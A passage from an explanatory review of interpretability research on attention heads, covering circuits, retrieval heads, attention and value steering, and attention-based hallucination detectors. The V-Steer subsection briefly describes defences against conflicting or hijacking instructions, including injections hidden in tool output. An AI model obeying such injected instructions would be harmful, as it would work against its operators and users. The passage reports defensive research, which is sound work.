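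| S-inhibition heads | "to" | the second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |

The signal about "John" contains both the name and its position, and the position matters more. When the researchers altered only the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the gap between the names fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads in this circuit therefore work as pointers, although their behavior on repeated random tokens would suggest that they copy.

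If this account is right and the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

### Backup heads

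When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, even though these heads seem to produce the answer. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect after the removal backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved in various ways, such as attending equally to both names.

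Kadem and Zheng report similar redundancy in BERT, where earlier researchers removed each of its 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little. They also report that the heads with the highest average attention weights were often not the ones whose removal did the most damage.

Redundancy makes it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model kept 87% of the gap between the names. If the circuit were complete, removing some of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is still working. This held for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets where the two results differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original gap of 3.56, so the full model evidently has other ways of finding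 the name.

The circuit leaves out the feed-forward networks, although the model failed at the task when the researchers removed all of them after the first layer. It also describes only one small model. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

### A head that lowers the word it attends to

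*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it usually helps. The head looks like a defect in the sentence about Mary because it attends to the right answer and makes the model less likely to predict it.

Their example is "All's fair in love and war". After "and", the earlier layers predict that "love" will repeat, because models readily repeat words from the text. The head responds by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. A heat map of this head would highlight "love", and a reader would probably take that as the word the model was about to repeat. The attention weight on "love" is large, but the value alignment with "love" is negative.

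McDougall and colleagues tested which tokens the head attends to and how it affects their predictions, across GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token would make it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting the token, the head gives that same token its highest attention score. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

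They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this account covers. They stripped the head of everything except copy suppression, so that it could read only from words the model was already predicting strongly (the top 5% of those in the text), and could only lower the logit of the word it read. They compared the stripped head with one whose direct effect on the output they had removed by averaging:

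effect explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(removed)

Here D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their original values. If removing the head moved them by 0.100 and reducing it to the behavior the account describes moved them by 0.023, the account would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured share was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head reads preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes.

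This account is unusually thorough because it covers what the head does on general text rather than on one kind of sentence. It still doesn't explain when the head acts strongly or weakly, or why training produces such heads.

Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that makes ablation misleading. In an invented example, the name movers add 3 to the gap between "Mary" and "John", and the negative heads subtract 1. Removing the name movers leaves nothing to predict "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads stop subtracting. The gap falls from 2 to 0, and the name movers appear to contribute 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in the task to the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McDougall and colleagues found copy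 suppression in models trained without dropout, so at least this part of the compensation needs another explanation.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that retrieve a fact from a long document. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. A head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle and the model writes the same token next. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

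They ran about 600 such tests on each model and called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads in each model qualified. Further training changed the scores little. The correlation between a base model's scores and those of its descendants was above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 between unrelated model families.

A high retrieval score shows only that a head looks at the right token at the right time. The causal evidence comes from masking the heads:

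- After the researchers masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on new needle tests. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage.
- On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two comparisons they report. Masking random heads had no significant effect.
- When a model reasoned step by step, masking retrieval heads hurt its answers considerably. It made little difference when the model answered at once, presumably because it was relying on what it had learned in training.

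The masked models still wrote fluent text. One was asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco. It should have found a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but it recommended something else. When models invented answers like this, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

The set of heads that retrieve changes from token to token more than these results suggest. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copied each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active per token, but 238 were active at least once. Masking the heads active at each step nearly eliminated correct answers, and reduced accuracy much more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. As the researchers masked more of the active heads, some of the usual retrieval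 heads became active in their place, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a Llama-2 model that were active in every test, which does not necessarily conflict with this. They counted a head as active if it copied at least one token of the needle, so the same head could be inactive for most of the other tokens. The comparison by Lin and colleagues is somewhat biased towards their conclusion, because they let the model answer first and chose the heads to mask based on which ones pointed to that answer.

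In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used masking to improve models. They had a model answer ordinary questions twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked, then trained it to prefer the normal answers. As controls, they masked the same number of other heads instead. The table gives scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tests, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

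| Heads masked to produce the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Only heads that are not retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

In Llama, masking other heads instead of retrieval heads produced about a third of the improvement, so the rest seems to be specific to retrieval heads. The largest relative gains came in tasks that require citing or ranking passages. In Qwen3, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to a few heads doing most of the retrieval in Llama, while Qwen3 spreads it across more heads.

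The retrieval score also misses any head that helps a model paraphrase, because it counts only exact copies. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead selects heads by how strongly they attend from a question to the relevant part of a realistic document. These heads were better at finding useful passages, but according to the paper, the reasons they work are not fully understood.

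### Blocking attention to see when facts arrive

Attention knockout tests where in the network a piece of information reaches the last position, whichever heads carry it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity in every head of several neighbouring layers, which stopped information from passing directly between those positions in those layers. Repeating this at different depths shows which layers matter for this transfer.

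One experiment tested two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should be continued with "Apple". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, but only in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words ("is owned by") reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about what kind of fact is needed before it receives information about the subject.

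Meanwhile, early feed-forward networks add facts about the subject at the subject's own position. By the upper layers, the subject's vector points towards many related words. Attention then selects one of them. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer pointed most strongly to the final answer. That share fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the subject. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th among the words that the subject's vector pointed to, and attention moved it to first place. An attention map would show an arrow from "by" to "Music", but not that the information behind it was "Apple".

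Knockout can miss information that reached the last position in earlier layers or passed through a third position. Geva and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking several layers at once, and the effects they found are real even if knockout missed others. Part of the damage may also come from the extra attention weight on the remaining words.

The order of events may differ between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward networks to recalling facts at the subject's last token.

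### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Most of this work shows which tokens a head attends to and what effect that has, but researchers still have to work out case by case why the head attends to those tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a more general method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models.

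They first used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each vector in the residual stream into features. A feature is a direction that is active only in particular circumstances, such as when the text mentions something yellow. Because a head's score is a dot product of two vectors that depend linearly on the residual stream, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ Bᵢⱼ + remainder

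Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position that reads, yⱼ is the strength of feature j at the position it reads from, and Bᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two. The remainder is whatever the features don't capture. Listing the largest terms shows why the score is high.

Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They expected it to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others, called discordance heads, do so when they clash. For example, if "yellow" has strength 2, "banana" has strength 3 and a concordance head's B for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to its score. If "red" also has strength 2 and B for "red" and "banana" is −0.5,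 that pair subtracts 3. The difference of 6 makes the weight on "banana", relative to the other words, about 400 times larger for "yellow" than for "red".

A map averaged over heads could show the same attention from the colour to "banana" in both cases, even though the answers are opposite. To test this explanation, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check simple sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

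The researchers also returned to induction, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

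The method explains a score, not a weight, so researchers must still search by hand for important competitors at other positions. The remainder can also hide the preceding step in the computation. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, its heads responded to a feature that marked the correct option, but the researchers could only partly trace how the model had computed which option was correct.

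### Whether a head keeps its role

Kamath and colleagues caution that their names for heads describe what the heads do on one prompt. In a follow-up, *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads from the same model on a broad range of text and found that a head's behavior there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Sometimes a head's broader role is a natural extension of its known one. One induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It chose where to attend by matching the sound of the words, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. A head that Kamath and colleagues had linked to multiple-choice answers turned out to select whatever the model was about to mention, and none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions.

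Another head had three unrelated functions. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words, and the two pieces of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Even the description of its function for years is slightly too broad, because the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Removing such a head to test one function would disturb the other two.

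A fourth head, which mostly attends between places and people, shows that an attention map can mislead because the word at a position may not reveal what information is stored there. In sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for instance, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

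Luger and colleagues suspect that single heads are often the wrong unit to study, since one head may have several functions and one function may be spread over several heads. They have no confirmed example of such a spread-out function in a real language model. They would like to split attention layers into parts that each do one thing, but they don't yet know how to do so faithfully.

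## Changing the attention weights to change the answer

If attention weights control a model's answer, raising the weight on a sentence in the prompt should make the model rely on that sentence more. A user could then mark the passage that matters in a long document, and a company could make its own instructions outweigh a user's. Attention steering attempts this by changing chosen weights while the model runs. In some experiments it gives almost complete control over the answer, and in others it changes almost nothing.

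### How steering changes a head

One method multiplies the attention weight of each position t by a factor mₜ, then divides by the new total so that the weights sum to one again:

ãₜ = mₜaₜ / Σₛ mₛaₛ

The factor mₜ is above one for text the model should use more, below one for text it should use less, and one for everything else. Another method adds a bias bₜ to the head's score sₜ before the softmax. Because exp(sₜ + bₜ) = exp(bₜ) × exp(sₜ), this multiplies the weight by exp(bₜ) before the softmax divides by the total. Zeng and colleagues point out that the two methods are therefore equivalent, with bₜ = log mₜ. For example, doubling a weight is the same as adding about 0.69 to its score.

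With both methods, changing one token's weight also changes the others, because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and someone doubles the second. The weights now add up to 1.3, and dividing each by 1.3 gives about 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, so the first token loses almost a quarter of its weight.

Steering can also partly activate an idle head, one that puts most of its attention on an attention sink. For example, if a head gives 0.95 to the sink, 0.04 to "France" and 0.01 to "The", multiplying the weight on "France" by ten and renormalizing raises it to 0.29. Most of the increase comes from the sink.

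The effect of changing the weights is also bounded, because a head's output is always a weighted average of the value vectors it reads. If the value alignments with "Paris" in some head all lie between −1 and 2, no choice of weights can make that head add more than 2 to the logit of "Paris".

### Highlighting part of a prompt

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang et al., 2023) introduced PASTA, the usual baseline for later work. PASTA multiplies the attention weights on highlighted text, but only in selected heads. It selects them by steering each candidate head separately and measuring performance on validation examples, which can take 1,024 trials in a model with 1,024 heads.

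PASTA also slows the model down. The fastest software for computing attention, such as FlashAttention, never stores the full table of weights, so PASTA has no table to edit and must use slower code. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this with a method called SEKA, which edits the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any weights:

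k′ = k + gPk

Here P projects the key onto certain directions, and g sets the strength of the edit. SEKA finds these directions by pairing a text with a question it answers and with an unrelated question, then comparing the keys of the same words under each. The edit adds g(q·Pk)/√d to the head's score, so unlike a fixed bias, it depends on the query q. SEKA edits only heads whose keys shifted enough between relevant and irrelevant questions, and these are mostly in the middle and later layers.

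One of their tests gives the model an old fact and a new one that contradicts it, then asks a question. The table shows the percentage of times the model favoured the new fact. The second column gives the results when asterisks mark the highlighted text, as a user might do in an ordinary prompt.

| Model | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
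| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 |

These are large effects. SEKA added only 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. Steering did less well on other tasks. When Gemma3-12B rewrote a biography with neutral pronouns, PASTA lowered its score from 93.9 to 68.5. PASTA also lowered Gemma3-4B's score for naming a person's occupation from 89.9% to 82.6%.

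Li and colleagues then removed parts of SEKA to see which mattered. Four of the five models kept most of the gain on conflicting facts when random directions replaced the learned ones, probably because enlarging any part of a key tends to enlarge the head's existing match. Using random directions and also editing every head was much riskier, and lowered Qwen3-4B's pronoun score to 42.0, compared with 93.1 without steering.

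SEKA also influences which part of a long text the model uses. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Highlighting roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passage made the middle the best position, but highlighting all 30 slightly worsened the usual weakness in the middle. In Qwen3-8B, editing between 41 and 48 of its 288 sets of keys made accuracy fairly even across positions. With PASTA, accuracy was generally lower than without steering. Highlighting therefore helps if someone already knows roughly where the answer is.

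### Scaling the values instead of the weights

Zeng and colleagues work on prompts where a company's system instruction conflicts with the user's. For example, the system instruction might tell the model to answer in English while the user asks for French. Their method, V-Steer, edits value vectors and leaves the weights alone:

1. The model reads the prompt once and predicts its first word. It keeps the keys and values of the prompt in memory, as language models normally do.
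2. For each head, V-Steer adds up the contributions cₜ of the system instruction to that word's logit, and does the same for the user's instruction.
3. It selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more.
4. In those heads, it multiplies the stored value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.
5. The model writes its answer from the edited memory.

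V-Steer's selection of heads is slightly coarse, because each group of heads in these models shares one set of value vectors. If V-Steer selects any head in a group, the edit affects the whole group.

On a benchmark of such conflicts called Control Illusion, three models obeyed the system instruction between 4.3% and 17.8% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With V-Steer, they obeyed it between 70.2% and 92.0% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B reached the 92.0% in a setting where it had obeyed 4.9% of the time without V-Steer. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system instruction never got any model above 31.7%.

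V-Steer can strengthen an instruction whether or not that instruction deserves priority. In prompts where a chief executive and an intern made conflicting demands, Zeng and colleagues used it to strengthen the intern's demands. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the chief executive 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1%.

They also compared V-Steer with attention steering, changing the weights the way PASTA does. Attention steering scored 58% to 79% on Control Illusion, lower than V-Steer in every setting, and made the model 2.4 times slower. Zeng and colleagues steered either the heads V-Steer had selected or all heads, without using PASTA's own search for heads, so a full version of PASTA might have done better. Attention steering still produced most of V-Steer's improvement, which is good evidence that the weights can control this kind of answer.

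It is less clear than it seems why scaling values should work better. Like a gate on the value vectors, V-Steer's scaling amounts to steering a head's weights and then rescaling its output. Suppose a head puts 0.1 of its weight on the system instruction, 0.4 on the user's instruction and 0.5 on the rest. V-Steer's multipliers turn these into effective weights of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.50, which add up to 0.95, so renormalising them to sum to one would hardly change them. In a head like this, renormalising has too small a side effect to explain the difference between the methods.

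The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when Zeng and colleagues chose the heads differently. The last column gives the share of outputs that broke down into repetition.

| Heads edited | Obeyed the system instruction | Broke down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | not reported |
| Those V-Steer selects | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those V-Steer does not select | 5.4% | 0.38% |

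The heads that V-Steer selects account for the whole effect. Editing the others too made little difference to obedience but produced more broken text.

Controlling which instruction the model follows somewhat reduced its general ability. Standard knowledge and reasoning questions contain no conflicting instructions to locate, so Zeng and colleagues tested a version that strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. This is a harsh test, because the user message contains the exam question. On MMLU, a broad exam, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 66.1 to 57.6. With a milder setting that multiplied the user message's values by 0.75, it scored 64.2, but obedience on Control Illusion rose only to 60.6%.

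V-Steer was less successful on a broader benchmark, IHEval. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 11.3 to 38.3, but V-Steer did not help when the conflicting instruction was hidden in the output of a tool. Very strong settings can also produce misleading scores, because an attempt to hijack the model fails when the model's output becomes incoherent, and the benchmark counts that as a successful defence.

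Zeng and colleagues tried to find the conflicting instructions automatically by grouping heads by where they attended and taking the stretch of text that each group attended to most. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version reached 34.2%, while treating the whole system and user messages as the conflicting texts reached 82.9% in the same setting. Attention maps were a poor guide to what V-Steer should edit, even though editing the right text worked well.

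### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested steering on ordinary text. They asked whether function words (in their usage, articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model carry information across a sentence. Each function word might collect information from the words before it and make it available to later ones.

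Some of their evidence supports this. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt the prediction of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. The pattern was not consistent in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B.

If the relay account is right, more attention to function words might improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya tested this with Relay-Aware Attention (RAA), which adds the same bias to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer. They tried biases from 0.1 to 2. A bias of 2 raised attention to these words by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

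| Model | Random seeds | Effect of RAA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain; at best 0.33 points better |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.03 points worse |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances and 1.53 worse at longer ones |

In OPT-1.3B the gains and losses cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but largely doesn't control it.

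The experiment is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The check that attention had moved covered only words five tokens back, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The LLaMA results rest on two seeds each, and the paper describes the harm in the larger model as preliminary. What the points measure is also unclear. The paper's only formula for "degradation" describes how attention falls with distance, and if the points refer to that, RAA was not a test of the model's predictions.

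The shift is also surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a weight by 7.4 before the softmax divides by the total, yet the rise was only 16% to 24%. Function words could already have had about 80% of the attention, leaving little to take, in which case RAA was a weak intervention. Alternatively, the measurement may include other words, since the starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also the average that the paper gives for all tokens at that distance. RAA would then have been stronger than reported, which would make the lack of benefit more informative.

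In an experiment that did not use RAA, Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models that lose attention faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. The model read four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text, and had to rank the right name above the other three. GPT-2 and a smaller related model scored between 10% and 17.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they couldn't do the task. As the distance to the target fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B improved from 35.5% to 58.5%, and OPT-1.3B from 36.0% to 84.0%.

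They present OPT's lead as evidence against attention, but their measurements suggest the opposite. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 89.7% in LLaMA and 81.7% in OPT, so the model that kept more attention retrieved more facts. The improvement with distance is better evidence for their view, because accuracy rose as attention fell. This evidence is also uncertain, because changing the distance to the target changed the spacing between the facts.

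Their most interesting contrast is between inserting commas between neighbouring content words, roughly where a clause might end, and inserting random content words. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, commas moved the correct word 50 tokens later up the model's ranking by 3,294 places on average, compared with 280 places for random words. In GPT-2, both insertions lowered the correct word's probability at a distance of 80 tokens, commas by 0.007 and random words by 0.029. The random words also went into random positions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the comma with the effect of its position.

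Dangal and Shakya attribute the contrast to what each intervention adds. Adding a comma creates a new position where the model can gather information from the preceding text, whereas RAA only makes the model attend more to existing positions. This is plausible, but calling the existing representations fixed, as they do, is an overstatement. RAA changes attention in every layer, so the vectors at those positions also change from the second layer on.

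### Less attention to a false claim

Steering can also push attention away from text. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, used steering this way on questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false, because the question is about the user's belief. Models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they answer whether X is true instead.

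In nine of ten models, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to a false claim when the model then answered wrongly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the claim's average share of attention was 0.022 before wrong answers and 0.016 before right ones. The difference remained when Nguyen and Salim controlled for the claim's length, since longer claims can receive more attention because they contain more tokens.

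To test whether this attention causes the error, they added a negative bias to the attention scores between each word of the answer and the claim, in every head and layer. They chose the bias strength for each model on 50 questions and tested it on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a bias of −2 raised correct answers about false claims from 59% to 71%. To check whether the bias simply made the model say yes more often, they also asked it whether the same claims were true. Accuracy on false claims in that task fell only from 83% to 80%, so the bias had mostly removed unwanted fact-checking.

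The other models hardly benefited. Averaged over true and false claims, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 64.1% in Qwen 3.5 9B and fell from 40.1% to 37.7% in Llama 3.2 3B. It changed by about one point or less in the remaining seven. Attention correlated with errors in nine models, but changing it had a clear causal effect in only one.

Nguyen and Salim got a much larger effect from a plain instruction than from the negative bias. When they told the models that their job was not fact-checking, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". The instruction can change how the model processes the whole prompt. The negative bias blocks only the direct route from the claim to the answer, because tokens after the claim already contain information from it and the answer can still attend to those tokens. A model that reasons before answering may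 also restate the claim, and the bias does not cover the restatement.

### Attention to a forbidden word

An instruction not to mention something has to name or describe it, so the model may attend to the concept it should avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compare this with a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and told it either to include a white bear or not to mention one.

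The model named the concept in 48.3% of its answers when asked to include it, and in none when told not to. The zero may overstate how well the instruction worked, because the researchers excluded answers that broke it from their analyses. Average attention to the concept's name barely differed. It was a reported 0.002 lower when the model had to avoid the word, although the two averages in the text, 0.001 and 0.012, imply a larger gap. A few heads in the middle layers attended to the word more when the model had to avoid it, by up to 0.068.

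Those heads might be keeping the concept active, or they might be helping to suppress it, since copy-suppression heads lower a word's logit by attending to it. The study measured attention without changing it, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It does show that a model can go from using a word often to avoiding it with little change in the average attention that word receives.

The forbidden concept still slightly influenced the answers, which were 0.012 more similar to it in meaning than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. Probes could also recover the concept from the model's activations, but less strongly overall than when the model had to include it. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore do not claim that the model shows the full white bear effect.

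### Why steering works in some cases

The successful experiments mostly increased attention to text that contained the answer or told the model how to give it. When a new fact conflicts with an old one, for example, a small shift from one to the other can change the answer. A preposition or comma rarely favours one answer over another, so extra attention to it is less likely to have an effect. The test with 30 passages fits this explanation, since highlighting the part that contained the answer helped and highlighting everything did not.

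What the values contain matters as well. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, split the effect of steering a token's weight a by Δa and its value v by Δv:

(a + Δa)(v + Δv) = av + Δa·v + a·Δv + Δa·Δv

Attention steering changes a head's output only by Δa·v, the change in attention weight times the value vector, so it achieves little if v contains nothing useful. Ge and colleagues found that relevance changed values about as much as keys. The two changes were only weakly correlated across the heads of Qwen3-4B (0.34), and keys changed most in the middle layers while values changed most in the late ones. Yet across five models and three tasks, editing both keys and values improved accuracy over editing keys alone in only two of 15 comparisons. When the highlighted text already contains the answer, directing attention to it is usually enough.

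Values more clearly help explain why adding a comma can do something that a bias can't. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) study activation steering, which adds a chosen direction, such as one for how familiar a name is, to the residual stream. They prove that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token can reproduce the effect of an extra prompt token on a head's output, but the edit has to change both the token's key and its value.

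For example, suppose an attention head reads one token with value 1 and relative weight 2, and other text with value 0 and relative weight 3. Its output is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 0.4. Adding a token with value 10 and relative weight 1 raises the output to (2 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 6 = 2. Reweighting the original text can't produce 2, because its values are only 0 and 1. But if the existing token's value changes to 4 and its relative weight to 3, the output is also (3 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 2. The proof covers one layer and assumes that the rest of the context stays fixed, so it doesn't show that editing a token can replace a prompt in a whole model.

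The choice of heads explains part of the difference between the experiments. RAA and the false-claim test applied one bias to every head, including heads with unrelated jobs, and SEKA did serious damage when it edited every head. But V-Steer worked almost equally well on all heads, so a broad intervention can work. Dangal and Shakya say they have not tried biases for particular heads or edits to values. Testing either method on both function words and the words that contain the answer, in the same model, would help separate the effect of the heads from the effect of the text.

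## Detecting unsupported answers from attention patterns

Attention weights may serve as a warning signal even where changing them does not affect the answer. Most research on such signals concerns hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the supplied text does not support. The detectors below score text that a model has already written, unlike probes that run before the model answers.

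### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied models that had the right facts in the prompt and still wrote something else. They suspected that these models attend too little to the supplied text and too much to their own output. For each head and each new token, they calculated

LR = C / (C + N)

where C is the head's average attention weight per token of supplied text, and N is its average weight per token that the model has already written.

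Suppose the supplied text has 200 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the text and 0.4 to the output. Then C is 0.6/200 = 0.003, N is 0.4/20 = 0.02, and the ratio C/(C + N) is 0.003/0.023 = 0.13. The ratio is low even though the text gets most of the attention, because the text is ten times as long as the output. If the head keeps the same split until the output reaches 100 tokens, N falls to 0.004 and the ratio rises to 0.43, so the ratio depends partly on the length of the answer.

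The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of output and feeds the averages to a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that the supplied text supports that stretch. For training data, Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages and labeled about half of the summaries and two thirds of the answers correct.

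The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of a classifier trained on hidden states from layer 28. In the "marked passages" columns, each detector receives the start and end of each passage. In the other two columns, it scores eight-token chunks, which is closer to real use.

| Trained on | Tested on | Marked passages, lookback | Marked passages, hidden states | Chunks, lookback | Chunks, hidden states |
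|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Neither detector is consistently better on marked passages. On chunks, the hidden-state detector does much better than the lookback-ratio detector on the task it was trained for, but worse on the other task. The lookback-ratio detector's score on that other task is still weak, at 0.66.

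The classifier's coefficients were positive for some heads, where more attention to the supplied text went with supported output, and negative for others, where more attention to the model's own output did. A detector trained on questions and tested on summaries scored 0.828 with the 100 heads that had the largest coefficients of either sign, but only 0.754 with the 100 most positive heads. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with itself. A warning from this detector therefore doesn't simply mean that the model attended less to its source.

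### Choosing among candidate continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the score while the model was writing:

1. The model samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each.
2. The detector scores each one from its lookback ratios.
3. The system keeps the continuation with the highest score, discards the other seven and repeats the process until the text ends.

This is the most direct use of attention weights to withhold text, and it doesn't change any weight. The detector, trained only on the news summaries, raised the share of correct summaries on a different news dataset, XSum, from 49.0% to 58.6%. On question answering, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%.

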